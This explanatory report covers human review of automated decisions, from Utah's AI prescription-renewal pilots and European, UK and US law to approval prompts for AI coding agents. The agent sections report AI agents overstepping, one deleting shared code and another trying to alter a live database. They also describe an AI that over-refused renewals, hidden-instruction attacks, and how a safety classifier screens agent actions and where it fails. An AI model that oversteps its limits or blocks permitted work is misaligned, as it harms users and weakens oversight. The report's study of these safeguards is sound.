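In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, the first or second physician accepted 97% of the AI's recommendations.

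The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician instead of approving them. Reviewers thought it had been overcautious in 31% of these. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 655 | The first reviewer agreed |
| Recommended renewal | 43 | The first reviewer wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal |
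| Recommended renewal | 22 | Neither reviewer accepted the renewal on the information available |
| Passed the case to a physician | 193 | The reviewer agreed |
| Passed the case to a physician | 87 | The reviewer thought the AI was overcautious |

The actual number of requests was much smaller. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no figure. The original contract would have ended the first phase at 250 patients, so the results probably cover fewer people than that, unless the state had already begun to count by drug group. With 250 requests, the 91% would depend on about 16 objections, so a slightly stricter reviewer could have changed it noticeably.

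The 97% figure favors the AI more than it seems to, because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had objected. That second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the state had required both physicians to approve each renewal, the rate could not have been higher than 91%. If disagreements over the AI's caution also count, the first reviewer agreed with the AI in only about 85% of all cases. Anyone setting a pass mark would have to specify which of these rates it applies to.

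Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state reported that they agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often disagree about whether to order another test. But it can't reveal mistakes that the physicians and the AI share, or anything the AI failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could look for both.

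After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. This gap matters as much as the missing safety data, because the office approved the pilot largely to improve access to care.

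Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to make it less overcautious and approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed caution in a new system and wrote that it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it. If Doctronic does make the AI less cautious, the agreement rates from the first five months will no longer describe the system in use. Mello similarly warned that vendors may change a product significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

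### Stricter terms for Legion and Nolla

Utah's later agreements include numbers that its agreement with Doctronic lacked. Under one of them, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must pass the case to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

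Utah let Nolla Health's AI do more than Doctronic's or Legion's, and asked for more supervision in return. Nolla's AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and write a first prescription for a cream or gel, whereas the other two can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
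|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew prescriptions | Renew prescriptions | Diagnose acne and write first prescriptions |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | One physician, for the first 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per drug group) | One physician, for the first 250 requests | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Pass mark for leaving this stage | None in the original contract | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
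| Review afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Legion can have no more than four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have exceeded the first limit, whether the state used the 91% or the 97% agreement rate. The comparison is rough because Legion's short list of drugs may be easier to judge.

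A pass mark also puts pressure on reviewers not to object. If Legion's own physicians check its AI, as Doctronic's do, a fifth objection would keep their employer from advancing. A rate above 98% might mean the AI is excellent, or that its reviewers have learned not to object. The state would need outside reviewers to tell the difference.

Nolla's rule on hard stops partly avoids this problem. A hard stop is a condition that bars the AI from prescribing, such as the patient being pregnant, being under 18 or having severe acne. The right answer is known in advance, so the state can count a miss as an error without relying on a physician's opinion. Nolla can apply to move to weekly review only after hundreds of cases with no misses.

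Nolla's early prescriptions all need approval from two physicians, which is also stricter than Doctronic's arrangement, where a second opinion could only reverse a refusal to renew. The office calls Nolla's two physicians "independent", which could mean independent of each other or of the company. Their time probably costs more than a $4.99 subscription brings in. Nolla therefore has a strong reason to reach the later stages quickly, and the state has to be willing to refuse to let it advance if the results aren't good enough.

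Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. This pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review. Doctronic's original contract requires the company to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but does not automatically bring back full review.

The state also applied what it had learned from the dispute over Doctronic's terms of service to its contract with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* bars Nolla's terms from disclaiming or limiting its liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and the office reviews those terms before launch. The contract also provides for auditors approved by the office to check de-identified data. Its 12 months begin when the product launches, while Doctronic's began at signature, about two months before its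 pilot went live.

### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Utah kept expanding the program in October. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that, in addition to Nolla, the state approved refills by August AI and care plans for pelvic floor therapy by Expect Fitness. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also announced outside evaluators.

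The medical board has more influence than it did in April. Its AI working group meets regularly with the office and gives feedback on proposals before the state approves them. Mello has joined the office's advisory group. The state has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Board members also have patients to see, and if they can't give each proposal enough time, their review could become nominal too.

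Doctronic's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. In its FAQ that day, the office still described any continuation as a decision it had to make, and did not mention whether any group of medicines had moved beyond full physician review. Without an extension, the licensing division could again treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. An extension would let the state bargain again, and it could ask Doctronic to accept the pass marks that Legion and Nolla have already accepted.

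## When does adding a person take an automated decision outside stricter rules?

Some of the strictest European rules on automated decisions about people apply only if no person takes part. A lender or employer claims this exemption by adding a reviewer. It may not have to ask anyone's permission, and it usually judges for itself whether the reviewer does enough. The American exemption for software that advises doctors is similar. Doctronic, by contrast, had to negotiate a contract before Utah would relax its rules.

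### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant and stopping a benefit can all qualify. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

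The ban does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a human reviewer really makes it. The rest of the privacy law still applies, but the organisation no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions or carry out the extra duties attached to them. In effect, the applicant gets human review before the decision instead of the right to request it afterwards, which is a fair exchange if the reviewer pays attention to the case.

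### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

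If the court had accepted this, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it, and the lender, which might have had that duty, generally didn't have the information. The court held in December 2023 that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer therefore can't take the agency's score outside Article 22 just by signing the refusal.

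The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, points out that the court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court set no percentage. The score probably counts as the decision if a bank's staff approve 10 of every 1,000 low-scoring applicants, but probably not if they approve 300.

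Neither figure shows whether the staff approved the right people. The test is close to an agreement rate, so a bank could in theory avoid the stricter rules by overturning scores at random, while a careful bank with a very accurate score might be subject to them. This problem is less serious because the rules give applicants more information and a right to object, which they may want even when the score is accurate.

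### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK organisations now have less to gain from adding a human reviewer to an automated decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". But since 5 February 2026, organisations can usually make solely automated decisions if they tell people about them and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are still banned with exceptions, so adding a person matters most for those decisions.

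The Public Law Project, a legal charity, correctly objected that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is concerned. But that right also gave organisations a reason to hire someone to approve decisions without properly reviewing them, and an organisation that admits it has automated a decision at least has to tell the people affected.

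The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify what counts in regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament. The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore isn't entirely automated if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never does.

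For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the privacy law, has proposed a demanding reading. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Doctronic's plan would fail this test once its physicians started checking renewals after they had reached the pharmacy.

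Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in August. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

Most employers the ICO spoke to believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to advance. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice many were making solely automated decisions. In one of its case studies, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as automated, even though the manager enters them.

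So the stricter rules can cover some decisions in a hiring round and not others. A machine rejects the unsuccessful candidates, although they have more reason to want a human decision than the successful ones, who get one. This is mostly because of the number of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places, which would take more than 800 hours to read at five minutes each. The ICO studied procedures, not outcomes, so its report doesn't show how many good candidates the managers missed.

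### The AI Act's filter

The EU's AI Act generally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems rather than exempting systems that have it. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they are for certain sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring of individuals and eligibility for public benefits. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, addresses whether adding a human reviewer changes a system's class. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the answer is that human involvement "has no effect", because it can't change the maker's intended purpose for the system.

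There is still a narrower exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing a person's assessment
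- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the file

In each case a person still makes the judgement, or no judgement is needed. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants the exemption read narrowly, and that a system can't use it if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Otherwise a company could avoid the stricter rules by dividing a hiring system into several "preparatory" pieces.

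The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a specialist who says this "matters enormously" for hiring and credit. A credit score is a profile, so a lender can't avoid high-risk status by describing the score as preparation for a loan officer's decision.

### What the negotiators exchanged

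The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified every system on the list as high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. That would have been close to a general exemption for systems with a human in the loop. In June 2023 Parliament proposed exempting systems that posed no significant risk, but a company claiming this exemption would have had to notify the authorities, who would have had three months to object.

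The final Act, adopted in 2024, let companies assess their own systems without waiting for an official reply. In return, they had to document the assessment and enter the system in a public EU database, and profiling always counted as high-risk. The drafts don't show who traded which clause for which, but companies ended up with a quicker exemption than Parliament wanted and a narrower one than the Council wanted.

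The parties soon reopened part of this deal. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have ended registration for systems that use the exemption. Parliament and the Council kept it, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration "crucial" for public accountability. But the same law deleted two items from the registration form, including the company's short summary of why its system is not high-risk. The public will be able to see which of the four grounds a company cites for the exemption, but only the authorities can ask for the reasoning.

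### Oversight duties and the two-person check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them, and can stay aware of automation bias. This duty will also cover medical AI. The article does not set what share of a system's errors people must catch.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would reject 70% of false matches, and their errors were independent, together they would stop 91%. In practice their errors probably aren't independent, because both are looking at the same blurred picture. The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the two-person check. The Council added an exception for policing, migration,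 border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the check as disproportionate. The final Act kept that exception, although these are the uses in which someone could lose their liberty because of a false match.

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for listed uses such as credit and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by their start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs its scoring system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

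### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if its output is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

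An employer that weights the software's score at 40%, and an interview and a CV at 30% each, needs an audit, but it can avoid one by changing the weights to 34% for the interview and 33% each for the score and the CV. Few managers choose people by formula, so most employers have to judge how much their staff rely on the score, and they have an interest in finding that their staff rely on it little.

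In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law's results by having 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters keep enough discretion to put it outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, which is the condition the title describes. Letting employers decide whether the law applies to them may also explain why nearly all the published audits looked good, since an employer with a worse result has a reason to conclude that it isn't covered. The audits mostly showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination, meaning that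 the software selected each group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group.

The city could have asked employers for the evidence that the students lacked, but it rarely found problems. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors faced the same vague definition, so these may not all be violations. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes heavy regulation of business, was still telling employers about these enforcement gaps.

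### How California narrowed its rules

California's privacy agency first proposed a broad definition of automated decision technology, then dropped much of it. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, for instance by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. A lender's scoring technology would still have been covered if a loan officer made the decision but relied heavily on the score. The rules give people notice of the technology, a right to information about it and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

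CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in February that the agency was exceeding its legal authority and that opt-outs should cover only significant decisions "made without human involvement". Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that other commenters feared the definition would include spreadsheets and calculators, and that Governor Newsom urged the agency to be cautious.

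In May 2025 the agency dropped "substantially facilitate". The new text covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the board then adopted this version largely unchanged.

CalChamber got the limit it had asked for, but the agency set conditions on what counts as involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only glances at a red rating would fail the second condition. One who studies the file and still nearly always follows the score would pass, because California's conditions concern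 what the reviewer does. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score might still be the decision in that case, since the European court considered how much difference the review makes to the outcome.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

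Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as lending, jobs and housing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. A score can influence a decision that a person makes, so adding a reviewer doesn't automatically take the decision outside the law. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the main requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law removes companies' broad duty to manage their systems' risks and instead gives people more information and, in some cases, a human review of the result. These measures help someone who suspects a mistake, but they are less useful against discrimination, which is hard to see in a single case.

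### One lender under each test

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and scores them with its own new software. It approves the 4,000 highest scorers automatically. A loan officer spends two minutes on each of the 4,000 lowest scorers and refuses 98% of them. For each of the 2,000 in the middle, the officer spends 20 minutes on the whole file and often disagrees with the score.

| Rule | Lowest scorers | Middle scorers |
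|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered, since a low score almost always means refusal | Probably outside |
| UK Act | Probably covered, but legal with safeguards | Outside |
| EU AI Act | High-risk from December 2027 | High-risk from December 2027 |
| California | Covered, unless two minutes is enough to analyse the file | Outside |
| Colorado | Probably covered | Probably covered, if the score materially influences the officer |

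California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already protects, so its rules may not cover much of this lender's data. New York City's law doesn't cover loans, but if the lender screened job applicants the same way, the law would require an audit for any stage where the score outweighed everything else.

The lender could try to take its decisions on the lowest scorers outside Article 22 by giving each of them a 20-minute review as well. That would add 1,200 hours of work a year, and might still fail if the officer went on refusing 98% of them. In the UK, the lender could instead stop the two-minute reviews, admit that it automates these refusals and offer a human review to anyone who asks. If 5% of the 3,920 people it refuses asked for one, 20-minute reviews would take about 65 hours a year. Those 196 people would get a much better review than they do now, but applicants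 who don't know they can ask, or have given up, would get no review.

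## How do approval prompts widen what AI agents may do?

Laws on automated decisions cover particular outcomes, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. No comparable law gives AI agents a general licence to act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Several parties separately decide what an agent may do.

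The developer chooses the default settings when it releases the agent, and customers can then change many of them. Banks, payment networks and online shops decide whether to accept an agent's orders. A regulator gets a say only if the agent does something that the law of its sector covers, such as pursuing a debt through the courts.

Developers themselves have written most of the human presence requirements for AI agents. The usual one is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks for a person's consent before taking an action. These prompts make customers more willing to give an agent access to their email or money. But a developer can usually drop a requirement it imposed on its own product without asking anyone.

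### From a proposed action to a finished one

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the AI model proposes a command that deletes a folder. The software connecting the model to the computer checks the command against the user's settings, which may allow it, forbid it or require consent. If they require consent, the software displays the command and runs it only if the user approves. The model then sees the result and proposes its next step. A long task can involve hundreds of these steps.

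In that design, fixed rules determine when the user gets a prompt. Some developers instead train the model to ask, which works only if the model recognises that an action is risky. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends considering fixed rules for higher-risk actions. A company that doesn't want an agent to change a database can give the agent read-only access, which is more reliable than telling it not to make changes.

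The user also has to understand the request. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has its coding agent CodeBuddy explain complicated commands in plain language. For a command that backs up a database, for example, the user reads that the original won't change. This helps people who can't read the command, but they depend on the explanation being right.

Approval prompts come in several variants, which demand very different amounts of attention.

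| Variant | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to each action | Approves or rejects every action before it happens | The original default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for commands and file changes |
| Standing permission | Approves a class of actions once | CodeBuddy remembers consent to edit files for one session, and consent to run commands for a whole project |
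| Required attention | Watches while the agent uses a sensitive site | OpenAI's Operator, on email sites |
| Automatic approval with a classifier | Sets the task and steps in if the classifier keeps blocking the agent | Claude Code's "auto mode" |

A classifier here is a second AI model that judges whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. A person who must consent to each action is in the loop, but under automatic approval they are at most on the loop, able to monitor the agent and step in, and they may not be watching at all.

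### How developers use prompts to release agents

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and presented user involvement as one of its main safeguards. Operator was supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and on some sensitive sites it paused if the user stopped watching. These safeguards helped OpenAI offer an agent that could spend a customer's money, even though the company admitted that the agent still made mistakes.

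Anthropic had similar reasons for requiring consent in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes internal incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code and another in which an agent tried to change a live database. The company attributes these incidents to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

Claude Code's auto mode removes most approval prompts. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files within the project because users can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

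The classifier reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's comments on them. Anthropic removes those comments so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A person who relies on an agent's explanation of its own command can still be misled by that explanation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on several of those plans. Large business customers could still choose, and their administrators can switch it off.

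This is a phased permission without a regulator, and it has a criterion for ending a phase. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That criterion is more definite than anything in Doctronic's original contract with Utah. However, the average user proved easy to outperform, and Anthropic itself chose the criterion, commissioned or ran the tests, and decided that its product had passed.

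### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August document. The earlier engineering post gave 93%. These are approval rates, so they don't measure how many dangerous commands users catch.

A controlled study gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

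The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. They caught six commands that it would have allowed, but approved 800 that it caught. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89% to just under 90%. The testers' own catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. Someone working on their own company's database might check more carefully. But real users also have deadlines, and they would have to do much better than the testers to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

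Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

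According to the launch document, an outside company made 720 attempts to trick Claude models through hidden instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But without auto mode, the same models failed against such attacks only 0.09% of the time on average. The test is therefore little evidence of what the classifier adds, though it is good evidence about the models themselves.

### Fatigue or justified trust?

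The fatigue reading is that people stop paying attention because the agent asks too often about things that don't matter. The fall from 17% to 5% supports it, and so does the contrast with plans, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people do engage with requests about things they care about.

Users themselves also reduce the number of prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for commands, and many of these rules permitted nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A strict default can therefore protect mainly the people who haven't changed it.

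Users may instead be learning when an agent deserves trust. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's instructions), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

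At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions make sense if the agent needs less correction.

Users' reasons for interrupting weaken the trust reading as an argument about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also often interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. These reasons suggest that users were paying attention to the work, but someone watching closely for bad design can still miss a dangerous command. Agents that run without prompts also have longer turns, which leaves more time to interrupt each one.

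The readings are compatible. An experienced developer may be right to trust the agent with routine commands and also be too tired to notice the rare bad one. Neither dataset includes the catch rate of people who supervise by interrupting. The 13.6% applies to people answering prompts, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure for people who watch.

Anthropic concluded in February that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers' results still support it, but they don't justify having no check at all, because the alternative that did well was a classifier built and tested for the purpose.

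The classifier also makes errors. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

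Auto mode also changes how much agents do. In the tester study, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. That is a large margin, but one of Anthropic's selling points is that users can leave agents running for hours on large tasks.

### Singapore's checkpoints

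Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January 2026, as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The version of 20 May describes four levels of human involvement:

- the person approves every action
- the agent asks at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time
- the agent asks only at critical steps or after a failure
- the person observes, perhaps by auditing the actions afterwards

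The framework doesn't recommend one level for everything, and it acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to require approval at chosen checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Users can add their own checkpoints, for instance for purchases above a certain amount.

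Requiring approval for fewer actions should reduce fatigue, because someone who gets three requests a day can read them. It also depends on choosing the right actions to review. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would remove nearly all the prompts. But a series of reversible actions can add up to something hard to undo, and a prompt at the last step may come too late for the person to understand what led to it.

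The framework also recommends that organisations audit their reviewers. It treats a low override rate, meaning that reviewers seldom reject or change what the agent proposes, as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very quick responses as a possible sign of fatigue. By that standard, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code deserves investigation. These measures are easy to collect and can identify a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds. But the override rate is just 100% minus the agreement rate, and an employee who knows that the company tracks it could reject a few harmless requests to look diligent.

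IMDA advises that systems refuse an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable. Similarly, when auto mode runs with no user to ask, it ends the process after repeated blocks.

### Buying with the person present or absent

Payments are a harder case because a customer may want an agent to buy something while they are away. IMDA's framework recommends that agents handling transactions use standard protocols, which are technical rules that let an agent, a shop and a payment company exchange the information they need. It names protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google.

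Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles purchases differently depending on whether the person is present. If they are present, they see the final basket and price and approve them with a digital signature. If they are absent, they sign an instruction beforehand, such as to buy two concert tickets for no more than £200 when sales open, and the agent can then complete a purchase that meets those terms. The protocol also signals to the payment network whether the person was present, so that a bank can treat the two kinds of purchase differently.

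In the second case, the customer has consented to a rule instead of a specific purchase. The agent could obey the £200 limit and still buy seats behind a pillar. The signed instruction wouldn't prevent this, but it would help to settle a dispute afterwards because it records what the customer asked for. The price limit caps the loss, much as the cap on Zoox's fleet limits the harm from a faulty vehicle.

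A payment rule of this kind has a big advantage over a prompt that a developer designs alone, because the shop and the bank could both lose money if the consent is unclear, which gives them a reason to insist on a proper record. They have less reason to care whether the customer checked the basket before signing.

### Financial regulators look at the whole process

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, consider checking outputs one at a time an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would for a process that didn't use AI.

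Suppose a bank's agent drafts replies to complaints and a clerk approves each letter. Every letter might look reasonable, even if the agent rejects valid complaints about one product far too often. The clerk can't see that pattern in a single letter. Someone responsible for the whole process would have to look at the totals, test the agent on complaints with known answers, and check whether the clerk ever changes a draft.

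The person responsible for the process won't see a particular letter before it goes out, so process responsibility is a poor substitute for approval when one mistake could be disastrous. A bank that sends a very large payment probably needs both. For thousands of small decisions, the regulators' position seems right, and it also prevents a bank from using a clerk's approval of a letter as an excuse when someone complains about its system.

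### Garfield.Law

The clearest case of a sector regulator approving something like an agent is in England and Wales. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim.

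The SRA emphasised in its announcement that Garfield "is not autonomous" and takes a step only if the client has approved it. The firm also promised supervision and monitoring, with closer oversight of claims during launch. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces. The regulator spent eight months on the application, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, but its announcement doesn't show whether the SRA proposed the client approvals or they were already part of Garfield's design.

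The system can't propose case law, a safeguard that needs no reviewer. Language models sometimes invent cases, and a solicitor might overlook a fictitious one in a long document.

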